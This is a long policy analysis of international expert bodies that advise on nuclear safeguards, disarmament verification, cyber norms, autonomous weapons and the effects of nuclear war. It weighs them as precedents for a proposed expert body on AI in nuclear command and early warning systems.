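The IAEA's safeguards are checks that governments do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI) has advised the agency's Director General on them since 1975. The Director General appoints its roughly 20 members, who have experience of nuclear technology or safeguards and serve in a personal capacity. They meet in private, and the IAEA does not normally publish their reports.

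The group has nevertheless had a lasting influence. In the 1970s its advice helped the IAEA set "significant quantities", the amounts of material at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The figure for plutonium is 8 kilograms. The IAEA uses these quantities to decide how often to inspect and how small a loss its inspectors should be able to detect. In the 1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, argued that a skilled designer would need much less, but the IAEA kept the figure.

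Experts on AI would have to choose similar thresholds, such as an acceptable rate of false alarms. This choice is partly technical, but it also reflects how much risk and expense governments will accept. If the experts make it in private, outsiders will find it hard to tell how much of the threshold came from science and how much from compromise.

SAGSI also contributed to the largest reform of safeguards. After the 1991 war, inspectors discovered a secret nuclear programme in Iraq, even though the IAEA had been inspecting the country's declared sites. The Director General, Hans Blix, asked SAGSI how to improve the system. After it made its recommendations in 1993, IAEA staff began studies and field trials, including tests of whether traces of dust could reveal undeclared work with uranium or plutonium. In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol,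 under which governments provide more information and give inspectors wider access.

The group deserves only part of the credit, because the failure in Iraq had made some reform almost unavoidable and the staff did much of the work. The group also had a receptive Director General, staff who could test its ideas, and a governing board that could turn the results into legal rules. Privacy probably helped too, since members could tell Blix that a method was failing without embarrassing a government in public. But privacy also means that when a Director General rejects the group's advice, hardly anyone outside the IAEA will know.

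A private group might suit nuclear-armed states, which would be more willing to discuss weaknesses in their warning systems if nothing were published. It would be of little use to the states that supported resolution 80/23, because they want to know what those systems do.

### The Secretary-General's disarmament board

The UN Secretary-General has had an Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters since 1978. It also serves as UNIDIR's board of trustees. In 2025 it had 15 members, plus the director of UNIDIR. The members included people from six of the nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain and India. Two of the members were Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated the New START treaty with Russia, and Anton Khlopkov, who runs a research centre in Moscow. Most members were diplomats, former officials or scholars of law and politics, and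 none worked as a scientist or engineer.

At the Secretary-General's request, the UN Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters spent two years studying how science and technology might affect peace and security up to 2045. It heard from officials of the IAEA, the OPCW and the test-ban organisation, and from outside specialists, including an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The UN published the results in July 2025 in *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters*.

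The board was alarmed at the idea of AI in nuclear command, and worried about shorter decision times, data tampering, and systems whose reasoning nobody can follow. It wanted humans to keep control of nuclear decisions until the weapons are eliminated, and warned that discussion of how AI and other digital tools combine with existing weapons was "lagging behind". But none of its 17 recommendations mentions nuclear weapons.

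Several recommendations restate governments' existing duties to obey international law when they develop new technologies, review the legality of new weapons, and act against malicious use. The board also recommended that governments agree on how to classify risks, invest in technology that helps verification, and consider whether they need new rules. Other recommendations cover training, the exchange of information, and closer work with companies, universities and campaign groups. The board wanted technology companies to join the UN Global Compact, a set of principles for responsible business.

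The more specific proposals are about institutions:

- Governments should hold structured discussions on military AI through the General Assembly's First Committee, and develop guiding principles on new technology through the UN Disarmament Commission.
- The Secretary-General should arrange regular meetings among the chairs of the scientific advisory bodies that already exist in disarmament, and consider calling a summit on the military uses of new technology before 2030.
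- UNIDIR should build a public database of good practice, if governments ask for it and pay for it.

The members also discussed a permanent UN body to monitor science and technology relevant to peace and security. They had two years to consider the idea, but decided it needed more discussion before they could make a firm recommendation. This is a setback for supporters of a body on AI and nuclear risk, because their proposal is a narrower version of the same idea and the board was made up of experienced people from six nuclear-armed states.

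Governments have since acted on one of the board's main proposals and obstructed another. The Geneva exchanges of June 2026 and the "structured dialogue" planned to follow them are close to what the board wanted. The board probably deserves little of the credit, because the Netherlands and South Korea were already leading this work. An American objection over an agenda item on emerging technologies kept the Disarmament Commission from meeting formally in 2026. The board had welcomed that item as an important opportunity.

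The last recommendation was that the Secretary-General should ask the board to return to the military uses of new technology. The board would not need to request this if it fully controlled its own agenda. The members also listed five possible topics for their next programme of work, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and compliance with existing commitments, and none was about technology.

### The missing host for AI in nuclear command

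An advisory board benefits greatly from its host organisation. At the OPCW, staff organise the board's meetings, inspectors explain which ideas would work at a chemical plant, and laboratories can test new methods. The Director-General has to respond to the board's reports, and so at least considers its advice. In return, the experts work mainly on the questions they are given, and others decide how widely to publicise their conclusions.

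These boards also share their host's financial troubles. UNIDIR, which the Secretary-General's board oversees, lost US funding in early 2025. The United States later restored part of it, but the institute still had a net loss of $1.3 million and abolished three posts. The board supported raising the UN's own contribution from $0.7 million to $2.1 million, but the increase could not arrive before January 2027. A standing body on AI and nuclear risk would be more financially secure if its basic staff were paid from the UN's regular budget, although that budget was also under pressure.

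No existing treaty organisation could host an expert body on AI in nuclear command. The IAEA's inspectors deal with nuclear material and the facilities that handle it, and have no authority over command systems. The test-ban organisation monitors for nuclear explosions. Neither employs people who examine missile-warning software, and no treaty obliges a nuclear-armed state to answer questions about it. If the Secretary-General begins to convene the chairs of scientific advisory bodies, as the board recommended, none of the chairs will be responsible for this subject.

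The General Assembly could supply some of what is missing by asking UNIDIR to provide researchers and a secretariat, and asking the Secretary-General to reply in writing to every report within a few months. But the Secretary-General does not run a warning system or employ anyone who can inspect one. Most of the advice would be for the nine nuclear-armed states, and the Assembly can only invite them to respond.

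## Groups of governmental experts on verification, cyber operations and autonomous weapons

Nuclear-armed states can ignore an advisory board's report because they had no part in writing it. In a group of governmental experts, their own officials help write the report and can block its publication. The UN has run such groups on nuclear disarmament verification, cyber operations and autonomous weapons. In each case, most nuclear-armed states took part, but the results varied widely.

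### How the General Assembly creates a group

A government that wants a group requests it in a draft resolution, normally in the First Committee. The draft sets the subject, the number of members and sessions, and a deadline. The committee votes on it, then the full Assembly. A majority is enough, so states can create a group over the objections of governments that will later be offered seats. The 118 states that voted for resolution 80/23 could therefore set up a group on AI in nuclear command without persuading anyone else, but they could not make the United States or Russia send an expert.

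Most groups have between 15 and 25 members. The Secretary-General chooses the countries, with help from the UN disarmament office, and must distribute the seats fairly among the world's regions. By custom, the five permanent members of the Security Council nearly always get one each. In a group of 25, that leaves 20 seats for the other 188 UN members, and more of them usually apply than there are seats. Some recent groups have consulted countries without a seat, but those countries have no say over the final text.

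Each chosen government names its own expert, usually a diplomat or an official from the foreign or defence ministry, sometimes with a scientist as adviser. The experts generally meet in private, for a few sessions of a week or two spread over one to three years.

The chair drafts a report, and the members go through it paragraph by paragraph. A member who dislikes a finding can ask to weaken the verb, attribute the finding to "some experts", or delete it. The chair often agrees, since otherwise there may be no report. Members who care about a contested sentence then have to decide, often on the last day, whether to give up the sentence or the whole report.

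The Secretary-General sends an agreed report to the General Assembly. The Assembly may simply take note of it or may call on all states to follow it. Such a call gives much more weight to a text written by two dozen officials.

### Nuclear disarmament verification

The verification groups are the closest precedent in subject matter, because their members had to discuss nuclear weapons without revealing how the weapons work. In 2016, at Norway's initiative, the UN General Assembly asked for a group of up to 25 members to study how verification could help nuclear disarmament. The group met in Geneva in 2018 and 2019 under a Norwegian chair. The P5, India and Pakistan had seats, as did countries without nuclear weapons, including Brazil, Germany, Japan and South Africa.

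The members agreed that verification is essential to nuclear disarmament, that negotiators would have to settle its role treaty by treaty, and that inspectors must not learn anything that would help a country build a weapon. Hardly any government would have disputed these points beforehand. The most useful conclusion was probably that every state may contribute to the work, including by developing its own verification methods, because nuclear-armed states could otherwise argue that the subject was too sensitive for anyone else.

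The Assembly asked a further group, which worked from 2021 to 2023, to consider whether governments should set up a group of scientific and technical experts to develop and test methods for checking that a state had dismantled its warheads. The experts would be much like the seismologists who prepared the test ban.

The 2021–2023 group, which included Russian and American experts, adopted its report by consensus even though Russia had invaded Ukraine while the group was working. The report left governments to decide whether to create a technical group, and the Assembly did not create one when it received the report in 2023. Most of the practical exercises on dismantling warheads took place outside the UN, notably in the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification.

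This precedent is discouraging for supporters of a body on AI and nuclear risk. The proposed technical group would not have inspected anything, and it had a successful model from the Cold War. Diplomats from nuclear-armed states were willing to discuss it for years, but their discussions did not lead to laboratories, exercises or a budget. An AI group that wants to test methods as well as discuss them would benefit from having that task in its first mandate.

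### Cyber operations, from a small group to a permanent forum

The UN's work on cyber operations has gone much further. Between 2004 and 2021 the Assembly set up six groups of governmental experts on the subject, and four of them each agreed on a substantive report.

The most important report came in 2015 from a group of officials from 20 countries, including the P5, Israel and Pakistan. They accepted eleven voluntary norms for peacetime. For instance, states should not deliberately damage another country's critical infrastructure or attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents. In December the Assembly agreed without a vote to call on all of the UN's nearly 200 members to be guided by the report.

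To avoid a veto, the experts mentioned four principles of international humanitarian law (the law of war), namely humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, without naming that law. Some governments feared that naming it would make cyberspace look like a legitimate battlefield.

That compromise broke down in the next group, which had 25 members and a mandate to say more about how international law applies. The group broke up in June 2017, after about ten months of talks, without a substantive report. The American expert wanted clear statements on self-defence, countermeasures and the law of war. Cuba's expert objected that these would legitimise military action in response to cyber operations. The 2015 norms survived because the Assembly had already endorsed them.

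In 2018 the Assembly responded with two rival processes. Russia sponsored a working group open to every UN member, and the United States sponsored another group of 25. Diplomats complained about the duplication, but in 2021 both bodies reached consensus. The smaller group also returned to the question its predecessor had failed to agree on. Its members named international humanitarian law and noted that it applies only in armed conflict, which partly answered the fear that the law would encourage conflict. They published national views on international law separately, so the group did not have to agree on them.

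The experience with cyber operations suggests that expanding a group from 25 governments to 193 hinders agreement less than one might expect. The governments most likely to block a text, such as the United States, Russia and China, sit in a small group anyway, and few smaller countries are willing to block one alone. An open group is slower, but governments cannot dismiss its conclusions on the grounds that they were excluded.

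A second open working group met from 2021 to 2025. It set up a directory, in operation since 2024, of officials whom other governments can contact during a serious cyber incident. In July 2025, after long disputes, including over which NGOs could attend, its members agreed to replace it with the Global Mechanism, a permanent body open to all UN members. The new body is due to meet in plenary every year and be reviewed every five years, with two thematic groups for more detailed work. Decisions still require consensus, but the body's mandate doesn't need to be renewed. A government can therefore obstruct the Global Mechanism's work but can't close it the way Russia closed the North Korea panel.

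The working group reached consensus in July, but when its results went to the First Committee that autumn, the American delegation argued that the report's references to gender "have no place" in a document on cyber stability. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, describe this as part of a wider change. The United States also demanded votes that year on several disarmament resolutions that the committee had long adopted without one. No decision rule prevents a new administration from turning against texts its predecessors accepted.

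A temporary group can therefore grow into a standing process. But 21 years passed between the first cyber group and the agreement on the Global Mechanism, and the Mechanism is still a forum for government delegations. It has no panel of scientists to investigate attacks or assess evidence. A body on AI and nuclear risk that followed the same path would gain permanence and wide membership, but it would need another source of technical knowledge.

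### Autonomous weapons: agreement on principles

The group on autonomous weapons has worked on how much control a human must keep, which is the question closest to AI in nuclear command. Autonomous weapons are systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

The group on autonomous weapons operates under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, not the General Assembly. The convention restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, and its 128 parties include every nuclear-armed state except North Korea. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the group's origins to three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016. The parties then created a formal group, which began work in Geneva in 2017. Any party may attend, so there are no seats to allocate. The Red Cross, academics and campaigners also contribute.

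In 2019 the members agreed that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (quoted by Bruun and colleagues). These principles are still the core of the consensus, but they do not specify what a person has to do, or when, to count as responsible.

From 2024 to 2026 the group on autonomous weapons had to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked from a single draft and revised it as governments commented. The group had 30 days of formal meetings over the three years, about half as much meeting time per year as the seismologists of the Cold War had.

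Much of the argument was about individual words. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on describing the weapons as "lethal". Most other governments wanted to drop the word, because it might exempt weapons that injured people or destroyed buildings without killing anyone. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only systems that identify, select and engage a target. New Zealand, Britain and others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that listing both might exclude too much. Bruun and colleagues see these disputes as disagreements over which weapons a future agreement would cover. A group on nuclear command should expect similar disputes over the definition of AI, since a narrow one could leave out most of the software that a government already uses.

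Most governments came to support the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria and Pakistan held that existing law already implies such control. The United States thought it useful guidance but not a legal requirement. India and Israel asked whether it would apply during design and deployment as well as use.

The phrase "context-appropriate" was popular partly because it lets each government decide what its own context requires. That flexibility is tolerable for weapons that range from a ship's missile defences to a drone hunting tanks, where one fixed rule would not make sense. Nuclear command has few enough functions for experts to take one at a time, and each needs a more specific answer than "context-appropriate". For example, they could ask what an officer must check independently before passing on a warning that a trained model has produced.

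### The last week of the expert group

The group held its final session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. At an earlier session, Belgium's delegation had warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks. The group seems to have done much the same. It adopted its report on the last day, and the transcript of a later preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records very different opinions of the report.

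The agreed elements, which In den Bosch called "a monumental result", include a description of the weapons, measures to reduce risk throughout a system's life, and provisions on accountability. They also require human control and judgement to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law. Britain and China welcomed the report. Austria's delegate said that it was much less ambitious than Austria had hoped. A few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute, and important paragraphs had been removed.

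Both assessments are fair. Rival military powers accepted a common text on human control of weapons, which they have never done for nuclear command. But Russia joined the consensus without changing its position. Its delegate, who also welcomed the report, told the same meeting that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise control.

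Governments can also join a consensus while recording their own interpretation of the text. On the final evening, Türkiye's delegate said that his country would accept the report on a "clear understanding" of how to read the elements, and he put that understanding on record (United Nations). Such statements help a chair reach agreement, but people who read only the report will not see how many interpretations governments attached to it.

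### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The elements then went to the convention's review conference in Geneva, held from 16 to 21 November 2026. According to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026) reported on the opening day that the United States preferred a five-year mandate for a non-binding text.

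The most detailed account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Løvold reports that the proposal had majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening, the proposal's main provisions were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

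Supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions on Friday night. At about two in the morning, the text still provided for negotiations on an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

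Løvold favours a treaty and relied partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the outcome is not in dispute. The group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The parties had already used the verb "elaborate" in December 2021, when they told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (reproduced in United Nations, 2022). The newer phrase "an instrument" is more definite than "possible measures", and the group now has an agreed set of elements to work from. This is progress, but it is modest for five years of work.

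Opinion in Geneva was divided much as it had been in September. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that others would see the glass as half empty (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, defended it as the most that consensus allowed. The Red Cross regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate for binding rules. JURIST reports that campaigners had counted 98 states that supported such rules or were open to negotiating them.

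### 163 votes in New York

Governments state their positions much more clearly in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). A year earlier, the First Committee had adopted the previous text by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The full Assembly then adopted it by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions.

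These majorities did not give the states in Geneva a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, called on the convention's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The parties were free to disregard this call, and those that opposed negotiations did so.

Bruun and colleagues point out that the majority could instead negotiate in the Assembly or outside the UN, as states did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Løvold now regards this as the only route for governments serious about legal rules. Both treaties are strong and have influenced some governments that never joined, but Britain and France are their only nuclear-armed members.

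A treaty on autonomous weapons may still be worthwhile even if some states stay out. Many countries could build or buy these weapons, so a treaty among 100 states would restrain a large share of the possible users. Only nine states have a nuclear command system. If those nine stay away, a treaty on these systems would restrain nobody, and an expert body would learn very little from the states that attend.

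### What the veto buys

The ability to block a report makes it much safer for a nuclear-armed state to send an expert. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states sat in the 2018–2019 verification group and in the 2015 cyber group, and eight are parties to the convention on conventional weapons. None of the nine attended the nuclear ban treaty's review conference in December 2026. The subject matters too, since joining the ban treaty means giving up nuclear weapons. A veto also does not guarantee attendance. The United States missed the June 2026 exchanges on military AI, even though participants could not have adopted a binding text there.

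States that take part and then accept a report make a political commitment to it, so breaking it brings criticism but no legal penalty. Such a commitment can give little protection. In December 2015, months after Russia's expert accepted the cyber norm against attacking critical infrastructure, hackers cut the power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. Britain and the United States later blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. The norm did not prevent the attack, but it let other governments judge it by a standard that Russia had accepted. A similar commitment on AI in nuclear command would be even harder to enforce, because outsiders would not see a breach inside a warning system as they saw the blackout.

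Because any member can veto the text, the final version is one that no member strongly objects to. The verification groups produced mostly general statements. In the autonomous weapons talks, the text was weakened in the final hours, although most participants had wanted a stronger one. Private meetings make the problem worse, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a paragraph was left out for being wrong or for being inconvenient to a member.

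That drawback is acceptable when the experts are negotiating promises, because governments keep promises better when they have agreed to the wording. Even a vague definition of human control could be a start if all nine accepted it. But the drawback is far too serious when the experts are reporting evidence. If tests showed that operators trusted an AI warning system too readily, a member planning to install one should not be able to delete the result. Governmental experts would be the right people to decide what their countries will promise, but someone else should publish the findings they base that decision on.

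## Scientific panels on the effects of nuclear weapons

Independent scientists already advise governments on what nuclear weapons do to people and the environment. The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) have had a Scientific Advisory Group since 2023, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly created a panel on the effects of nuclear war, as the group had suggested. Three nuclear-armed states voted against the panel and all nine remain outside the treaty, so the two bodies are a fair test of what scientific advisers can achieve without the nuclear-armed states.

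### A panel that three states opposed

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/238 on 24 December 2024. It asked for an examination of the "physical effects and societal consequences" of a nuclear war, from the first days to the following decades and from a single locality to the whole planet. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page by the UN disarmament office, lists seven research areas:

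- nuclear and radiation studies
- atmospheric sciences and climate
- earth and life sciences
- the environment
- agriculture and biology
- public health and medicine
- the behavioural and social sciences, including economics

The panel must submit one comprehensive report to the Assembly in 2027, with key conclusions and a list of subjects that need more research. The Assembly did not ask the panel to recommend policies.

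Only Britain, France and Russia voted against. In committee, 144 states had supported the draft, including China and eight NATO members, according to UNA-UK, a British association that promotes the UN. The British government argued that the panel would provide no new evidence and would not bring a world without nuclear weapons any closer.

The members will mostly review existing papers, but specialists in soot, crops and radiation seldom work on the same report, and the UN has not brought them together on this subject since the 1980s. UNA-UK called the British position short-sighted, arguing that research on the effects of nuclear weapons helps governments reduce the risk of war. It added that Britain's own nuclear tests had caused lasting harm. Nobody can say before 2027 whether the report will help disarmament, though a government could object to almost any research on nuclear weapons on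 the same grounds.

A year later, six nuclear-armed states voted against resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command. The panel on nuclear war probably met less resistance because these states do not have to describe their forces or publish a policy, and the scientists can finish the report without their help.

### A survivor, two weapons laboratories and a poultry specialist

Secretary-General Guterres appointed the 21 members on 17 July 2025. Governments nominated some candidates, and others came from a public call. The UN's *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* adds that he consulted UN agencies and had to balance regions and genders. Members serve in a personal capacity. They include a British scientist, Andrew Haines of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, although Britain voted against the panel.

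UNODA's *Members of the independent scientific Panel on the effects of nuclear war* lists Ana María Cetto, a Mexican physicist and former deputy head of the IAEA, as chair. Masao Tomonaga, one of her deputies, was two years old when the Nagasaki bomb exploded 2.5 kilometres from him. He became a blood specialist and spent his career treating survivors and studying their leukaemia. Manvendra Dubey is an atmospheric scientist at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Zhao Wuwen works at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The panel also includes an Austrian who models supply chains and a South African animal scientist who works with the poultry industry. Their expertise matters because a large nuclear war might kill more people through hunger than through blast and fire.

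The panel includes staff from two weapons laboratories, which makes it hard to dismiss the members as campaigners. But Dubey and Zhao cannot share their employers' secrets with the panel, and a scientist who works at a weapons laboratory may feel less free to speak than a tenured professor.

The panel held its first meeting over two days in 2025. The Japan Times reported that its members set up seven working groups and planned to meet every three months. On 21 October, Cetto spoke to the First Committee about the panel's work.

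Tomonaga told reporters after the first meeting that he hoped to influence nuclear-armed states by showing that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race". He also said that a world without nuclear weapons was impossible unless governments gave up deterrence. Few people have a better right to that opinion, but human extinction is a much stronger claim than most published research supports, and the panel had barely started work. An official who wanted to ignore the report could quote those remarks as proof that the panel had decided on its conclusions in advance. Members of an AI panel would be wise not to make public predictions until they had finished their work.

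### The consultation of April 2026

The Assembly told the panel to hear from the widest possible range of people, including the Red Cross, campaigners and affected communities. On 30 April 2026 it held a consultation at UN headquarters during the NPT review conference, when many disarmament diplomats were already in the building. Government representatives, scientists, international organisations and campaigners attended, according to *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) by Human Rights Now, a Japanese human rights group.

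Participants wanted the panel to combine climate science with epidemiology, economics and international security. Some asked it to include the perspectives of Indigenous peoples, affected communities and younger researchers. Campaigners also wanted regular contact with outside experts, since a single meeting gives them little chance to comment on the evidence as it develops. Others discussed how governments could use the findings in risk reduction and future disarmament talks.

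Human Rights Now describes general support for the panel's work at the event, which is unsurprising because critics had little reason to attend. Such consultations can help scientists identify effects they have overlooked, but they are less useful for finding weak points in an argument. To find those, the panel would do better to send draft chapters to specialists who doubt its assumptions, including some in the three governments that voted against the panel.

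### The study of 1988

The UN's previous study of the subject appeared in 1988. It resulted from General Assembly resolutions passed in 1985 and 1986, when many people worried about "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and chill the planet. The experts concluded that a major nuclear war would carry a high risk of disrupting the environment worldwide, and that its indirect effects could kill more people than the explosions.

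It is difficult to trace any change in nuclear policy to the study. The United States and the Soviet Union had already signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, and the end of the Cold War explains the later deep cuts much better. The UN did not commission another study for almost four decades, although climate models improved greatly in that time.

The same could happen to the new panel, because the Assembly asked it for one report and made no provision for updates. A lack of updates is less of a problem for the effects of nuclear war than it would be for AI, which changes much faster.

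### The ban treaty's Scientific Advisory Group

The TPNW group is more likely to keep its work current. Researchers at Princeton University proposed it in 2019, and the treaty's parties created it at their first meeting, in Vienna in 2022. Its co-chairs note in *The Scientific Advisory Group* (Lewis and Mian 2025) that the parties to earlier nuclear weapons treaties had never set up such a body.

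The group started work in February 2023 with 15 members nominated by the parties. They serve in a personal capacity and come from governments, universities, international organisations and civil society. Their fields include nuclear physics, verification, meteorology and public health. Although no party has nuclear weapons, some members work in countries that do. For example, Zia Mian is at Princeton, and Sébastien Philippe, who also sits on the nuclear war panel, teaches at the University of Wisconsin.

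The group reports to each meeting of the parties on relevant science and answers their questions. It can also propose giving advice that nobody has requested. The Secretary-General's disarmament board seems to have less freedom.

The members used their freedom early, recommending in October 2023 that the General Assembly commission a study of nuclear war. Treaty parties took the idea to the Assembly in 2024, and the study panel had its members by July 2025. Twenty-one months is quick for the UN, but the idea was already about ten years old, and the group was advising governments that already wanted to draw attention to the effects of nuclear weapons.

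In March 2025 the group updated its findings in a working paper. *Key Findings and Recommendations from the TPNW Scientific Advisory Group* (Mian and Kütt, 2025) summarised the paper for delegates. The group suggested research into how military exercises could lead to the use of nuclear weapons by mistake, and proposed that nuclear-armed states give notice of such exercises and suspend them in regions in crisis. Other recommendations concerned radioactive fallout, notably in Kiribati, a Pacific state where Britain and the United States set off more than 30 nuclear explosions.

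Lewis and Mian describe no recommendations about AI. The group's mandate covers the risks associated with nuclear weapons and new developments in science, so it would allow work on AI. The work on exercises comes close to the subject, since a trained model that monitors for signs of attack might misread an exercise. But the fields the co-chairs name do not include machine learning. The group can coordinate temporary working groups of specialists, so it could bring in AI experts for a year or two, much as the OPCW did.

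A nuclear-armed state would have another reason to be wary of the group's advice. In August 2025, for the eightieth anniversary of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings, the members called on scientists to act to end the nuclear weapons era. The OPCW's board also serves a treaty that bans a weapon, but nearly every country has joined that treaty, so its purpose is not in dispute. The nuclear-armed states reject the TPNW's purpose, so they will see its scientists as working for the other side, even if those scientists are independent of governments and scrupulous about evidence.

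### The review conference of 2026

Mexico's *Review process of the mandate and terms of reference* (2025) explains that the group's first term was due to end at the treaty's first review conference, where the parties would decide whether to renew it. Mexico wanted the parties to consult the group, the Red Cross and campaigners beforehand, and to consider how to fund the group's work.

The conference took place in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, an analysis by a consultant on AI policy (Perera, 2026), reports that the parties made the group permanent. If so, the group no longer has a renewal date, and no nuclear-armed state can vote to close it. According to Perera, the parties will next meet in late November 2028. A group that worked on AI would have to publish between meetings.

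The parties adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They called for human control of nuclear weapons and warned that AI and other new technologies in command and early warning systems "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons", as quoted in an Associated Press report on 95.5 WSB. The tentative wording is appropriate because outsiders know little about these systems. Austria, Mexico and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) held a separate event on the subject during the week, which ICAN moderated.

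All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, and the rest of the declaration helps explain why. Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reported that the parties attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies". The parties also promised dialogue with states outside the treaty, but a government that bases its defence on deterrence will be reluctant to send experts to a meeting of states that call deterrence a fallacy.

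Guterres said in a video message to the opening that nuclear weapons "do not make us safer" and urged every remaining country to ratify the treaty, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). He had also appointed the nuclear war panel, so a sceptical government could question whether he would choose experts neutrally, though a panel with members from Los Alamos and China's weapons academy is a good answer to that doubt.

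### Whether the evidence moves governments

ICAN's director, Melissa Parke, argued that the conference had already influenced nuclear-armed states. Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before the conference, and France moved during it to widen its compensation law for people harmed by French tests. Parke said both governments knew the conference would discuss the issue. The timing is consistent with her claim, but veterans and islanders had campaigned for decades, and ICAN has an interest in crediting the treaty.

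Science did play a part in the French case. In their 2021 book *Toxique*, Philippe and the journalist Tomas Statius used declassified military documents to argue that France had underestimated the radiation doses people received in Polynesia. President Macron acknowledged that year that France owed the territory a debt. Independent researchers can evidently put pressure on a nuclear-armed state when they have the records. But compensation for past tests costs only money and does not affect France's current nuclear forces.

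The best evidence that research influenced nuclear policy itself comes from the 1980s. Mikhail Gorbachev said years later that the nuclear winter models of Soviet and American scientists had been a great stimulus to act. One of the Soviet modellers, Georgiy Stenchikov, is now on the UN panel. Gorbachev may have overstated the models' influence in hindsight, and a failing economy and an expensive arms race also gave him reasons to act. Even so, few leaders name research as one of their reasons. The Soviet modellers belonged to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, so their findings reached him from an institution he had reason to trust. A UN panel does not have that advantage in London, Paris or Moscow.

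Scientists need people to carry their findings into government. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from a Stockholm workshop, makes this point about the UN panel. Pugwash, which has brought scientists from rival countries together since 1957, wants a parallel effort to connect the new assessments to policy. An expert body on AI could begin that work before it published anything, for example by asking defence ministries which questions they want answered.

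The audience for this research also includes states without nuclear weapons. NPT News Review's *The Security of All Peoples* (2026) argues that because a nuclear war would threaten everyone, research on its effects should come from all over the world. It recalls the Bandung Conference of 1955, where Asian and African governments called for a ban on nuclear weapons and delegates proposed joint research on the effects of testing. The TPNW group similarly urged the parties in 2025 to build their own capacity to model nuclear war and review other countries' estimates. With that capacity, a government in Africa or the Pacific would not have to rely on figures from nuclear-armed states. This would give it more influence in debates about nuclear weapons, but would have less effect on what nuclear-armed states do with them.

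### Open science and secret software

The nuclear war panel can work without the owners' data because most of what it needs is public. Modellers start with assumptions about how many weapons explode, how powerful they are and what they hit. They estimate how much would burn and how much soot the fires would send into the upper atmosphere. A climate model then calculates how far the soot would spread and how much it would reduce sunlight, temperature and rainfall. Crop models estimate how much of the harvest would be lost to the colder weather, and economists work out which countries would run short of food once exporters stopped selling.

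Estimating the amount of soot is among the most uncertain steps, but scientists can test parts of the calculation against real events. Dubey, for instance, has studied how wildfire smoke cools the climate. Outside researchers also estimate the size of the arsenals, which Perera puts at about 12,200 warheads worldwide. Targets are secret, and an official might object that his country does not aim at cities. The scientists can reply by publishing results for several sets of targets.

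AI in nuclear command is much harder for outsiders to study than the effects of nuclear war. The panel on nuclear war studies how bad a war would be, and wildfires provide some evidence of how smoke behaves. AI mainly affects how likely a war is, and there are no comparable events from which to measure that. Warning software is also secret, differs from one country to another and may change with the next update, whereas smoke behaves the same way whichever country's weapons produce it.

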